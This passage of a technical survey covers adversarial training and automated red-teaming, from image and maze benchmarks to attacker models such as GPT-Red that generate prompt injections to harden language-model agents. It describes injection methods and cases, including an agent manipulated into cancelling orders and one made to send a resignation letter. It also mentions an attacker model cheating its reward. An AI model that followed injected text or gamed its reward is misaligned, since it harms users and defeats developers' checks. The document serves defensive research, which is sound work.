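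For the second part, suppose the loss on blurred images falls from 1.0 to 0.8 between two uses of blur, and four of the ten training steps in that interval used fog. Fog then gets 40% of the credit, or 0.4 × log(1.0/0.8) ≈ 0.09. If R_v is the total reward for attack v, N_v the number of times the program has used it and N the total for all attacks, the attack's score is:

exp(αR_v) + √(2 log N / N_v)

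The first term is larger for attacks with high rewards, and the second is larger for attacks the program has rarely tried. The constant α sets the balance between them. The program picks the next attack at random, with each attack's probability proportional to both its score and an importance weight that the developer assigns.

The bandit method improved only slightly on choosing attacks at random. On CIFAR-10, the weighted average robust accuracy rose from 33.5% before fine-tuning to 51.4% with random choice and 51.8% with the bandit method. The 0.4-point gap between the two methods is about as large as the variation between runs. On SVHN the bandit method had a clearer advantage, 57.8% against 55.9%. Including the attacks in training provided most of the protection, and choosing when to use each one added much less.

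### Searching a scene generator for failures

The methods so far start from a fixed collection of images and alter them. Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, search for difficult scenes that no collection may contain. They use a procedural generator, a program that turns a list of numbers into an image and its correct label. The numbers control features such as the lighting, the layout of a room or the pose of a person. If u is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, the worst-case error of a network with parameters θ is:

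W(θ) = max over u in [0,1]^d of ℓ(θ, u)

Here ℓ is the network's error on the scene that u describes. There is no original image and no ε, so the attack can use any scene the generator can produce. Nugent and Deng built four generators, with 13 to 69 parameters each. One produces wavy surfaces with a chequered pattern, and the network estimates which way the surface faces at each pixel. For two others, the network marks the pixels that belong to a chair, and for the last, it locates the joints of a human figure.

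The search uses an evolutionary method called CMA-ES. Each searcher keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over the generator's parameters, draws a few scenes from it and moves the distribution towards those with the highest error. This needs only the errors, so it works even if nobody can compute a gradient through the generator. The training algorithm, Simple-PAT, goes as follows:

1. Create 16 searchers, each with its own distribution over the generator's parameters.
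2. At each of 20,000 training steps, draw 14 scenes from every searcher and 32 from the whole parameter space at random, for a batch of 256.
3. Render the images and their labels.
4. Run the network on all of them.
5. Compute the error on each scene, using the measure that will later serve for evaluation.
6. Use these errors to update the searchers' distributions. In practice the program pools two training steps for each update, so that a searcher doesn't settle on a peak that is about to disappear as the network changes.
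7. Compute the gradient of the average loss over the batch with respect to the network's parameters.
8. Update the network.
9. Every 40 steps, replace the weakest quarter of the searchers with new ones that start at random points.

Every scene both guides the search and trains the network, so training runs about as fast as it does on random scenes. By comparison, each step of a PGD search adds computation.

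The resets in step 9 keep searchers from getting stuck on a low peak or all gathering on the same peak. A searcher's fitness is the sum of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for the worst error it found recently and one for its distance from the nearest other searcher. Two searchers at the same very hard scene would each score about 1 + 0. A searcher at a moderately hard scene far from the others might score 0.5 + 0.8 and outlast them both.

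Nugent and Deng divided the parameter space of the surface task into 262,144 cells and counted how many of the algorithm's training scenes fell in each. The most heavily used 0.1% of cells received 176 times as many scenes as under random sampling. A network trained on random scenes would need 176 times as much training to be trained on as many scenes from those cells.

### Testing with 150 million queries

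Nugent and Deng compared Simple-PAT with training on random scenes and with two methods that also draw scenes at random but emphasise the harder ones. One trains only on the worst 5% of each batch, and the other gives more weight to scenes with higher loss. For each task, they trained five networks per method with different random seeds.

To find each network's worst case, they ran six search methods with a million queries each, compared with about five million scenes in all of training. They then tested every network on the worst scenes found for the other 24 networks on the same task, which brought the total to 150 million queries per task. CMA-ES found the worst scene for 45 of the 100 networks, and three other methods found the rest.

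The table gives the average worst-case error over five seeds. The chair tasks use cross-entropy, the average of −log(p) over the pixels, where p is the probability the network assigns to the right answer. A network that answered 50% for every pixel would score 0.69.

| Task | Generator parameters | Random scenes | Best other method | Simple-PAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface direction | 25 | 43.4° | 37.4° | 27° |
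| Chair, simple scenes | 13 | 4.78 | 3.21 | 2.16 |
| Chair, full scenes | 69 | 2.50 | 2.23 | 0.87 |
| Human pose | 49 | 742 mm | 691 mm | 389 mm |

Across the four tasks, Simple-PAT reduced worst-case error by a factor of 2.11 compared with random scenes and 1.75 compared with the best other method on each task (both geometric means). Error on typical scenes rose only slightly. On the pose task, the median error rose by 1.1 cm, while the worst-case error fell by 35 cm. The remaining failures are still serious. On the worst chair scenes, even the hardened networks did worse than predicting 50% everywhere.

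The results also varied between training runs. On the surface task, four of the five seeds had worst cases between 19.1° and 28.3°, but the fifth reached 44.3°, no better than training on random scenes. With so few seeds, the advantage over three of the four baselines (one of them random scenes with a different optimiser) wasn't statistically significant. When Nugent and Deng repeated the experiment with fifteen seeds, the average advantage remained and was now significant, but two of the fifteen networks still had worst cases above 40°. Other Simple-PAT networks had an average error of 15.7° on the scenes where these two failed. The failures therefore seem to depend on what each run happened to miss, so a developer would have to test the particular network they plan to use.

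On the simple chair task, strong attacks broke the defence. Against Simple-PAT networks, CMA-ES, the search method used in training, found an average worst-case error of 0.072. TuRBO, which fits a statistical model to the errors found so far and searches near the best point, found 1.71. Even testing a million random scenes found 0.383. Against networks trained on random scenes, CMA-ES and TuRBO were about equally effective, at 4.52 and 4.44. Simple-PAT had removed the failures that its own kind of search could find but left others, so testing only with CMA-ES would have made the task look almost solved.

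The design of the generator can also hide failures. In an early version of the simple chair task, moving an object slightly also changed its colour, seemingly at random, so the error changed erratically and the searches had little to guide them. Searching each Simple-PAT network directly found an average worst case of 1.13, but scenes found for other networks raised it to 3.11. After Nugent and Deng made the colours independent of position, the two figures were 1.77 and 2.16. Even with a smooth generator, they can't tell whether a search has found the true worst case. Random sampling would find it eventually, but there is no limit on how long that could take.

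### Why hard samples must be solvable

Nugent and Deng's method needs every scene to contain enough information to determine the right answer. Otherwise, the worst case is an ambiguous picture, and the searchers converge on scenes from which the network can learn nothing useful. The chair generators therefore limit how much one object may hide another, because nobody could identify a chair from its legs alone. The same condition limits ε in ordinary adversarial training. On MNIST, an attacker with ε = 0.5 could turn every digit into the same grey image.

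Similarly, a rule that favours high-loss samples will keep selecting a mislabelled image, because the image's loss stays high until the network memorises it. Choosing samples by difficulty could give poisoned data more influence, unless the developer can rely on the labels. A procedural generator avoids this problem by computing its own labels, as long as nobody tampers with the program.

In reinforcement learning, a designer often can't tell whether a task is solvable. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, 2020) trained an agent to navigate mazes while a second network placed the walls and the goal. If the second network is rewarded only for the agent's failure, it learns to put the goal where no path reaches it.

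Their method, PAIRED, adds another agent and rewards the maze designer for the difference between the two agents' scores. This difference estimates the first agent's regret, which is how far its score falls short of the best possible. Suppose solving a maze earns 1 point, minus 0.01 for each move. An impossible maze gives both agents zero, so the estimated regret is zero. If only the second agent can solve a maze, the estimated regret is 0.4 if it takes 60 moves and 0.8 if it takes 20. The designer therefore earns most from the easiest mazes that the first agent fails. As that agent improves, the designer has to build harder ones, much as an improving opponent provides harder games in self-play.

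Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on mazes designed by people. In one called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against a pure worst-case designer and 0% for those trained on random mazes. In another, called Maze, the rates were 18%, 0% and 0%. The researchers also proved that the first agent minimises its worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, though training may never reach one.

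Training a network to design good mazes is also hard. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which edits existing mazes instead. ACCEL keeps a store of mazes with high estimated regret, trains the agent on one of them, and then adds or removes a few walls. If the edited maze also has high regret, ACCEL adds it to the store. Starting from empty rooms, ACCEL produced increasingly complicated mazes, and its agents solved nearly all of the test mazes, compared with less than 80% for the next best method. The approach assumes that small edits change the regret only slightly, much as Nugent and Deng's search needs error to vary smoothly with the generator's parameters.

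Both methods estimate regret, because nobody knows the best possible score in every maze. PAIRED's estimate is zero for a solvable maze that defeats both agents. ACCEL uses the average amount by which the agent's results exceed its own predictions. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, argue that current estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and that this gets worse in larger environments. Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, add that regret does not measure how much a level differs from those the agent has already met, so they also select levels for novelty.

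*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses a simpler rule. It ranks levels by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This value is highest when the agent succeeds half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. The rule therefore excludes impossible levels without estimating the best score an agent could get on them. But it also excludes solvable levels that the agent always fails, which are the ones that matter for worst-case performance.

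## Training language models against attacks written by another model

Adversarial training follows the same loop for a language model as for an image classifier, but the developer needs a different way to search for the worst input. PGD changes pixels in small steps, and text can't be changed that way. A program can compute the gradient for the numbers that represent a token inside the network, but a small step in that direction usually produces numbers that match no token. Trying every combination is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ passages of 20 tokens.

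Some attacks use gradients to choose which tokens to swap, building a string that makes the model comply when added to a prompt. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, point out that these methods often need the model's parameters and many queries, and that the results transfer poorly to other models and settings. Gradients are also unavailable for some goals, such as making an agent send a private file to a stranger, because the attack succeeds or fails only after the agent has taken many actions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives this as a reason for using reinforcement learning instead.

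The developer therefore trains an attacker model. It writes an attack, a program tries the attack on the defender model, and the reward makes successful kinds of attack more likely in future. In the notation used earlier for images, the goal becomes roughly:

min_θ max_φ E_t [ P(success; θ, φ, t) ]

Here θ is the defender's parameters, φ is the attacker's, and t is a task drawn from the training set. P is the probability that the attacker's text succeeds on that task. PGD starts a new search for each image, but φ carries over from task to task, so the attacker can reuse what worked before. The disadvantage is that the defender trains only against attacks that this attacker tends to write.

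### One round of GPT-Red's training

GPT-Red is an attacker model that OpenAI announced in July 2026. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained it with about as much computation as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a recent production model. Most of its attacks are prompt injections. In a direct injection, the attacker uses a user message to try to override higher-ranking instructions, such as the app developer's. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants text in something the target model reads while working, such as an email, web page or file.

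The training scenarios come from ordinary tasks that OpenAI already used to teach its models to browse, write code and handle email. A round goes as follows:

1. Pick a task and a defender model to carry it out.
2. Pick a place where the attacker may write, such as one search result, and a goal, such as making the defender leak (simulated) private data. The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the original content of that place.
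3. Let the attacker test drafts. A tool inserts each draft into the task, runs the defender and reports what happened. The attacker revises its text and submits a final version, and the program discards the test runs.
4. Check that the final attack follows the rules. If it doesn't, the attacker's reward is zero.
5. Insert the attack and let the defender continue the task from that point.
6. Reward the attacker if it achieved its goal, and the defender if it resisted and finished the user's task.
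7. Update both models.

Step 2 limits what the attacker can change, as ε does for images. The attacker may change a single tool response or a few unimportant files, but never the user's instructions to the agent. Some scenarios also limit the length or format of the text.

Step 4 is necessary because reinforcement learning rewards any attack that succeeds, even one that cheats by editing something no real outsider could reach. In tasks where the goal is to get past a refusal, the checks also reject attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for a translation. When the attacker replaces an image, the new image must keep the facts the user's task depends on so the task stays solvable, as with the mazes and chair scenes in the previous section.

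The defender's reward in step 6 depends on completing the original task as well as resisting the attack, because an agent that refused to open any email would resist every injection sent by email but would be useless.

An attacker is considerably stronger when it can test its drafts. Wallace and colleagues gave a fixed attacker the same number of queries either as independent attempts or as a sequence in which it could learn from each result. The attacker broke more scenarios with the sequence, and this advantage grew with the number of queries.

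A controlled experiment tested whether training the attacker helps the defender. It compared three ways of training a smaller GPT-5-series model: against a fixed attacker, against a fixed attacker that could test drafts, and against an attacker that learned alongside it. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests. During that run, the share of successful attacks rose and fell repeatedly as the attacker found new strategies and the defender learned to resist them. Simple attacks came early and complicated ones late, so training followed a curriculum without any rule for measuring difficulty. Later versions of the attacker were better at breaking almost every version of the defender, including old ones, so the attacker didn't seem to forget what it had learned.

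The finished GPT-Red attacks well even in unfamiliar settings. OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026) compares it with people on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition. GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while the human competitors found one in 13%. It also attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it made the agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and cancel another customer's order. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases, because anyone with access could use it to attack other systems.

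### When the attacks become too similar

In early runs with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The reward encourages this because a successful attack earns the same amount no matter how often it is repeated. The defender then gets little practice against other kinds of attack.

Wallace and colleagues' remedy was to train the attacker against many defenders, especially ones that resist different types of attack. An attack that works on one defender may then fail on another, so the attacker benefits from finding each defender's particular weaknesses. In one experiment, they trained an attacker against nine fixed models and then tried the attacks that had worked on each model against the other eight. Many failed on at least some of the others, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them. When only the attacker was trained and the defender was frozen,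 the attacker improved mainly against that defender and became more prone to repeating itself.

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem with much smaller models. Their method, AdvGRPO, first trains an attacker on its own, then alternates between ten update steps for the attacker and ten for the defender. The defender trains on batches that mix harmful requests, which it is rewarded for resisting, with harmless ones, which it is rewarded for answering helpfully. GPT-4.1 scores the outputs.

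AdvGRPO learns by comparing several attempts at the same request. If r is the reward for one attempt, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, the attempt's advantage is:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose one of the attacker's four attempts succeeds, giving rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. The successful attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all four fail, the program sets every advantage to zero, so the group contributes nothing to training.

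The attacker needs a head start. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that if both models start untrained, the defender dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. When they removed the head start, the attack success rate (the share of test prompts that produced harmful content) rose on all four of their safety tests, including from 21.8% to 32.1% on WildJailbreak. These figures are averages over three runs, and the runs without the head start had a standard deviation of 17 points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

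In Self-RedTeam, a 2025 method by Liu, Jiang and colleagues, one model plays both attacker and defender. AdvGame, published the same year by Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, trains a separate model for each role, using comparisons between better and worse outcomes. The table gives results for the same 7-billion-parameter defender, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. HarmBench is a standard set of harmful requests, WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests, and DAN is a collection of prompts that tell a model to ignore its rules. The last column shows the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests in the XSTest test that the model answered.

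| Defender's training | HarmBench, attack success | WildJailbreak, attack success | DAN, attack success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No co-training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7-billion-parameter attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14-billion-parameter attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% |

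AdvGame produced the most robust defender, but it refused nearly a fifth of the harmless requests in XSTest. The AdvGRPO defender refused far fewer of them. On WildJailbreak's harmless requests, however, the AdvGame defender answered 94.4%, while the AdvGRPO defender trained against the larger attacker answered 88.8%, so neither method is clearly better at avoiding needless refusals. Training against the larger attacker produced a more robust defender on every safety test.

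AdvGRPO's attacker came to present its requests in only a few ways. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies that other researchers had proposed. A bonus for less predictable wording increased variety slightly but was hard to tune. A method that keeps the predictability of the wording stable left the dominant strategy unchanged. Both remedies act on the choice of individual tokens, but an attacker can word the same trick in many ways.

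They suspect that this lack of variety is why the defender still failed on 24.0% of the DAN prompts, which look different from the attacks it trained on. They suggest rewarding new strategies directly or training against a pool of different defenders, but they tested neither. GPT-Red's results make the second idea promising, but it might not work as well at this scale because OpenAI's models and computing budget are much larger.

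An attacker trained on its own can still be versatile. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter attacker against fixed targets, with its goals given in plain language. The attacker did better on goals that were not in the training than the same model had before training. One of Bullwinkel and colleagues' attackers, trained alone against GPT-4.1 in conversations of up to five turns, succeeded on 82% to 93% of harmful requests against three models not used in its training. This seems to conflict with the narrow attackers that Wallace and colleagues got from the same approach. The targets may explain the difference, since the three models were small and probably much easier to break than OpenAI's recent ones. Neither experiment shows how much a defender would gain from training on these attacks.

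### GPT-5.6 and the attacks kept out of its training

OpenAI finished GPT-Red, then used it to generate injections and mixed them with ordinary tasks in GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders in GPT-Red's own training. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had supplied attacks for several models before GPT-5.6.

Wallace and colleagues measured how often each attack succeeded against a defender model. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of the attacks and kept the stronger half for testing, which shows whether resistance to weak attacks extends to strong ones. Most methods in the previous section would instead have trained on the hardest samples. They also held out one dataset from each kind of task, such as web search, and excluded agentic coding altogether.

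GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each of these held-out sets, and 89% in the best case. That is a large improvement over the start of its training, but a substantial share of the attacks in the hardest set still worked. Some of the failures may be grading errors, which Wallace and colleagues say can keep any model from reaching 100%. The stronger half also came from the same attacker as the weaker half, so it tests resistance to better attacks more than to new kinds of attack.

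In another test, GPT-Red attacked a series of OpenAI models, starting with GPT-5.3, in scenarios from the competition mentioned above, and could query each model and revise its attacks. The average success rate per attempt fell with each new model and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. This rate isn't comparable to the 84% for GPT-5.1, which is the share of scenarios where GPT-Red found a working attack. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the attacks people had written for the competition, but those were a fixed set, written before the model existed.

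The repeated exercise is a fairly demanding test because the attacks were adaptive. However, GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-Red had never trained against GPT-5.6. A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would probably succeed more often.

The largest improvement was on a class of direct injections that an early version of GPT-Red had discovered. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. The test attacks came from an attacker that specialised in this class, so the result shows that training can largely repair a known weakness, but it is weaker evidence about weaknesses that nobody has found yet. OpenAI also changed many other things between the two models, so the controlled experiment with the smaller defender is better evidence that the attacker's training caused the improvement.

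GPT-5.6 Sol, the main version of the model, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Indirect injections remained harder to resist. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average success rates of 3.77% against Sol and, for the other two versions, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. An agent can't ignore everything in an email or a web page, because the information it needs is often in the same text as the attack.

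OpenAI found no loss of ordinary capabilities from this training. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments, the defender's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 73.5% to 73.3%. Image classifiers usually lose much more accuracy on clean images. This may be because the features they give up carry useful information, whereas an injected instruction is usually separate from the information a language model needs.

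Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red had less practice with images, attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports a result consistent with this. The updated model, released in August, resisted multi-turn jailbreaks only about as well as its recent predecessors, though OpenAI regards that test as a rough guide.

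The same document shows how quickly a fixed test stops being informative. The August version of Sol scored 100% on an older set of injections hidden in connected apps, but GPT-5.5 Instant had done the same months earlier. GPT-Red still got through the July version in 3.77% of its indirect attempts. OpenAI designed and ran nearly all of these tests, so outside figures are particularly useful.

### Results for GPT-6 Astra

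OpenAI continued the method with its next main model, released in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to GPT-Red's indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per attempt, and that resistance to direct ones reached 99.99%. It also includes a test by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, using 1,810 attacks from its public competitions that covered coding, computer use and other tools. Gray Swan estimated that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

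Much of the difference between 99.79% resistance and an 8.5% success rate could come from counting. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts were independent, an attacker making fifteen of them would succeed at least once 44% of the time at Sol's rate of 3.77%, and 3.1% of the time at Astra's 0.21%. Real attempts aren't independent, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, and Gray Swan used different attacks from OpenAI. Even so, a low success rate per attempt gives limited protection when an attacker can keep trying.

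Gray Swan's attacks date from the first half of 2026, so they were not designed against Astra, and an adaptive attacker might do better. The company also tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so the result may not be due to training alone. But the attacks came from outside OpenAI, so the fall from 27.0% to 8.5% is some of the best evidence that the hardening also works against attacks unlike GPT-Red's.

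Astra also seems to have narrowed the gap in jailbreak resistance. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models against multi-turn attackers that were held out of training and differed considerably from the training attackers.

### Retraining an agent after release

OpenAI had begun to harden ChatGPT Atlas in this way before GPT-Red. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. In December 2025, OpenAI described a loop in which an attacker model searches for prompt injections that work on the current agent. OpenAI then trains an updated agent on them, prioritizing attacks the agent currently fails to resist, and the attacker searches again.

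OpenAI's attacker model tests its draft attacks in a simulator, which returns a full record of the agent's actions and reasoning. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, so the model has an advantage over them. In one attack it found, the user asked only for an out-of-office reply, but an email planted in the user's inbox made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

OpenAI issued a security update that month because the attacker had found a new class of injections. The update gave all Atlas users a retrained agent and strengthened the safeguards around it. The company also uses the attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions it gives the agent, since some weaknesses are easier to fix outside the model.

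OpenAI's announcement gives no attack success rates from before and after the update, so it doesn't show how much the retraining helped or how long the benefit lasted. OpenAI expects attackers to keep adapting and thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. If that is right, the agent will need repeated retraining for as long as it is in use.

OpenAI also plans to add techniques from real attacks to the loop. This should shorten the time between a new attack and a defence against it. But it also gives outsiders some influence over what the next version of the agent learns from, even if OpenAI imitates their attacks instead of training on the original text.

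## How far hardening carries over to attacks not seen in training

GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every set that OpenAI held out of its training. But an attack can be new to a model in several ways, and hardening carries over to some much better than to others. The model may have been trained against the same attack, with only the input being new. The attacker may also make larger changes than the developer allowed for, use a different type of attack, or study the hardened model and build an attack specifically for it.

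### New inputs under the same attack

Robust accuracy on test images usually measures how well protection carries over to new images, because the network has trained on a similar attack but not on those images. An attack exploits the same unreliable features in many images, so a network that relies less on those features is also better protected on images it hasn't seen. The protection is weaker than on the training images, and Rice and colleagues found that the gap widens if training runs too long.

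Text can be harder to protect. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) hardened text classifiers against TextFooler, an attack that replaces important words with near-synonyms, such as "faintly" for "poorly" in a film review. On new texts, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 5.5% to 17.7% for film reviews and from 11.6% to 43.2% for tweets. The attack still succeeded most of the time, even though the classifiers had been trained against it. This may be because TextFooler runs a new search for each text and English has many near-synonyms.

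### Larger changes

For every image that a network classifies correctly, there is a smallest change δ* that makes the network get it wrong. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of test images for which this smallest change is larger than ε:

ρ(ε) = share of images x with ‖δ*(x)‖ > ε

For images the network already gets wrong, δ* is zero. Adversarial training is meant to raise δ* above the training budget, but it provides much less incentive to raise it further. Some images end up with a δ* well above the budget and others with one barely above it. This is probably why the MNIST network trained at ε = 0.3 lost its accuracy soon after ε exceeded that value.

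A network's robustness at one attack budget is a poor guide to its robustness at a larger one. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measured the accuracy of 30 hardened networks across a range of budgets. Under ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, one CIFAR-10 network got 70.3% of images right and another got 58.9%, but the second did better once the changes were large enough. Varying the ℓ2 budget moved 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks by at least five places in the ranking.

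### Changes measured by a different norm

A small example shows why a classifier that is robust under one norm may not be robust under another. Suppose an image consists of five numbers, (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and a classifier labels it positive if its score is above zero. Classifier A uses only the first number, so its score is 1. Classifier B adds the other four, so its score is 2.

Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker may change every number by up to ε. Lowering four numbers by 0.5 each brings B's score to zero, but A's score doesn't reach zero until ε = 1, so A is twice as robust. The ℓ1 norm instead limits the total of all the changes. The attacker then needs a total of 2 to defeat B but only 1 to defeat A, which makes B twice as robust under this norm.

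In general, a linear classifier with weights w tolerates a change, measured in the ℓp norm, of up to:

score / ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The divisor for ℓ∞ is the sum of the absolute weights, as in the earlier two-number classifier, so relying on a few inputs helps. For ℓ1, it is the largest absolute weight, so spreading the weight over many inputs helps. Neural networks are more complicated, but training them against attacks bounded in one norm can also leave them exposed to attacks bounded in another.

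The usual attack budgets for CIFAR-10 allow very different changes to an image. An ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels moves each of the image's 3,072 numbers by at most 3% of the brightness range. An ℓ1 budget of 12, on a scale from 0 to 1, lets the attacker move twelve of those numbers across the full range. Training only on ℓ∞ attacks never exposes a network to such a change. An ℓ2 change of 0.5, spread evenly, moves each number by only about 2 levels, which an ℓ∞-trained network should tolerate.

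The table gives the robust accuracy of some of the CIFAR-10 networks that Scionis and colleagues tested, measured under their strongest combination of attacks at these budgets.

| Network trained against | Under ℓ1 attack | Under ℓ2 attack | Under ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, best in the study under ℓ∞ | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| ℓ∞, ResNet-18 | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| ℓ2, ResNet-18 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
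| ℓ1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |
| ℓ0 (few pixels) | 0.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

The two ResNet-18 networks are the fairest comparison because they share a design and come from the same earlier paper. The one trained on ℓ2 attacks did 13 points worse than the other under ℓ∞ attacks but 39 points better under ℓ1. The network in the last row ranked first against changes to a few pixels, but an ℓ∞ attack made it misclassify every test image.

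The network trained on three norms at once didn't collapse under any of them, but the ResNet-18 trained only on ℓ2 attacks did better on all three. The two networks come from different research groups and probably differ in other ways, so this isn't strong evidence against training on several norms.

### Many types of attack at once

Attackers can also distort an image in ways that norms describe badly. Shifting an edge by a pixel, for example, changes some brightness values a great deal, although the picture looks much the same. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 hardened CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack, including shifted pixels, altered colours and changes to JPEG compression, each at 20 strengths. They scored a network h against an attack P as follows:

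100 × accuracy of h under P / accuracy under P of a small network trained on P

The best average score was 67.8, so hardening carried over fairly well to a typical attack in the set. But no network scored above 3.3 against the attack it handled worst, and every network's accuracy fell below 10%, the rate of random guessing on ten classes, under at least one attack. The set includes very strong attacks, but the score accounts for this by comparing each result with what direct training achieves.

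Measures that help against a single known attack were less reliable on this benchmark. Adding a million synthetic images raised the average score but hardly changed the worst one. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst score, because the networks became less robust to elastic distortions, which bend the image. Smaller networks generally did better than larger ones. Dai and colleagues suggest this may be because larger networks overfit to the types of attack they train on. The benchmark predates the current record networks, which may do better.

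### Training on samples no real attacker could use

Generating realistic attacks can be slow. AIMED, one of the attacks that Dyrmishi and colleagues studied, alters Windows malware files and runs each new version in an isolated environment to check that it still works. This takes about 45 seconds per sample. PGD takes 0.002 seconds because it only alters the list of numbers that a malware classifier computes from a file. The altered list may not match any working program, but a developer might hope that training on such samples still helps.

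Retraining a malware classifier on samples from one attack, PGD, gave it almost no added protection against another, AIMED. The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and Dyrmishi and colleagues retrained it once on altered versions of 1,500 malware files. Its accuracy against AIMED was 76.25% before retraining, 76.83% after retraining on PGD samples, and 95.24% after retraining on AIMED's own samples. Using 6,000 unrealistic samples instead of 1,500 made no difference.

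PGD needs gradients, which a random forest doesn't have, so the researchers generated the PGD samples on a neural network. This may have made the samples less useful. But samples from MoEvA2, a gradient-free search method that respected some of the file format's rules, didn't help either (75.75%).

The changes that produced the unrealistic samples differed from AIMED's in both direction and size. The cosine similarity between PGD's and AIMED's changes was 0.39, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Dyrmishi and colleagues also divided the size of each change by the distance from the original malware to the nearest harmless file. The average was about 42 for AIMED and 0.02 for PGD, so PGD exploited weaknesses much closer to the original files.

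The same comparison turned out differently for a neural network that detects botnets (networks of hijacked computers) from their traffic. On one dataset, PGD training raised accuracy against a realistic attack from 0% to 100%, as much as training on that attack did. PGD and the realistic attack changed the data in similar directions (cosine similarity 0.88), and both relied mainly on the number of bytes sent through a single port.

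Hardening a tweet classifier with misspelled words raised its accuracy against TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms, from 11.6% to 19.2%. Training on TextFooler itself raised it to 43.2%. The misspellings changed the classifier's internal representations in a similar direction to the synonyms, but covered a smaller range of those representations. TextFooler training carried over much better to PWWS, another attack that uses synonyms, raising accuracy from 18.5% to 45.0%.

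Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, argue that most defences for text protect against changes to characters, words or whole sentences, but not all three. Their detector uses a language model to generate several texts with the same meaning as the input, then combines the predictions for all of them. The developer doesn't need to know which type of attack to expect.

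Dyrmishi and colleagues tested only up to four times the original number of unrealistic samples, which is too few to support their conclusion that if a few don't help, more never will. Their results do suggest that a developer should compare realistic and unrealistic samples before generating millions of the unrealistic ones, which are easier to produce. The 95.24% result is for new files under the same attack. They didn't test the hardened malware classifier against a different realistic attack.

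### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Hardening changes where a model fails, and an attacker who can query the model can search for the new failures. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) found that adaptive attacks got past most of the language-model defences tested, including many that had stopped almost all attacks in their original evaluations.

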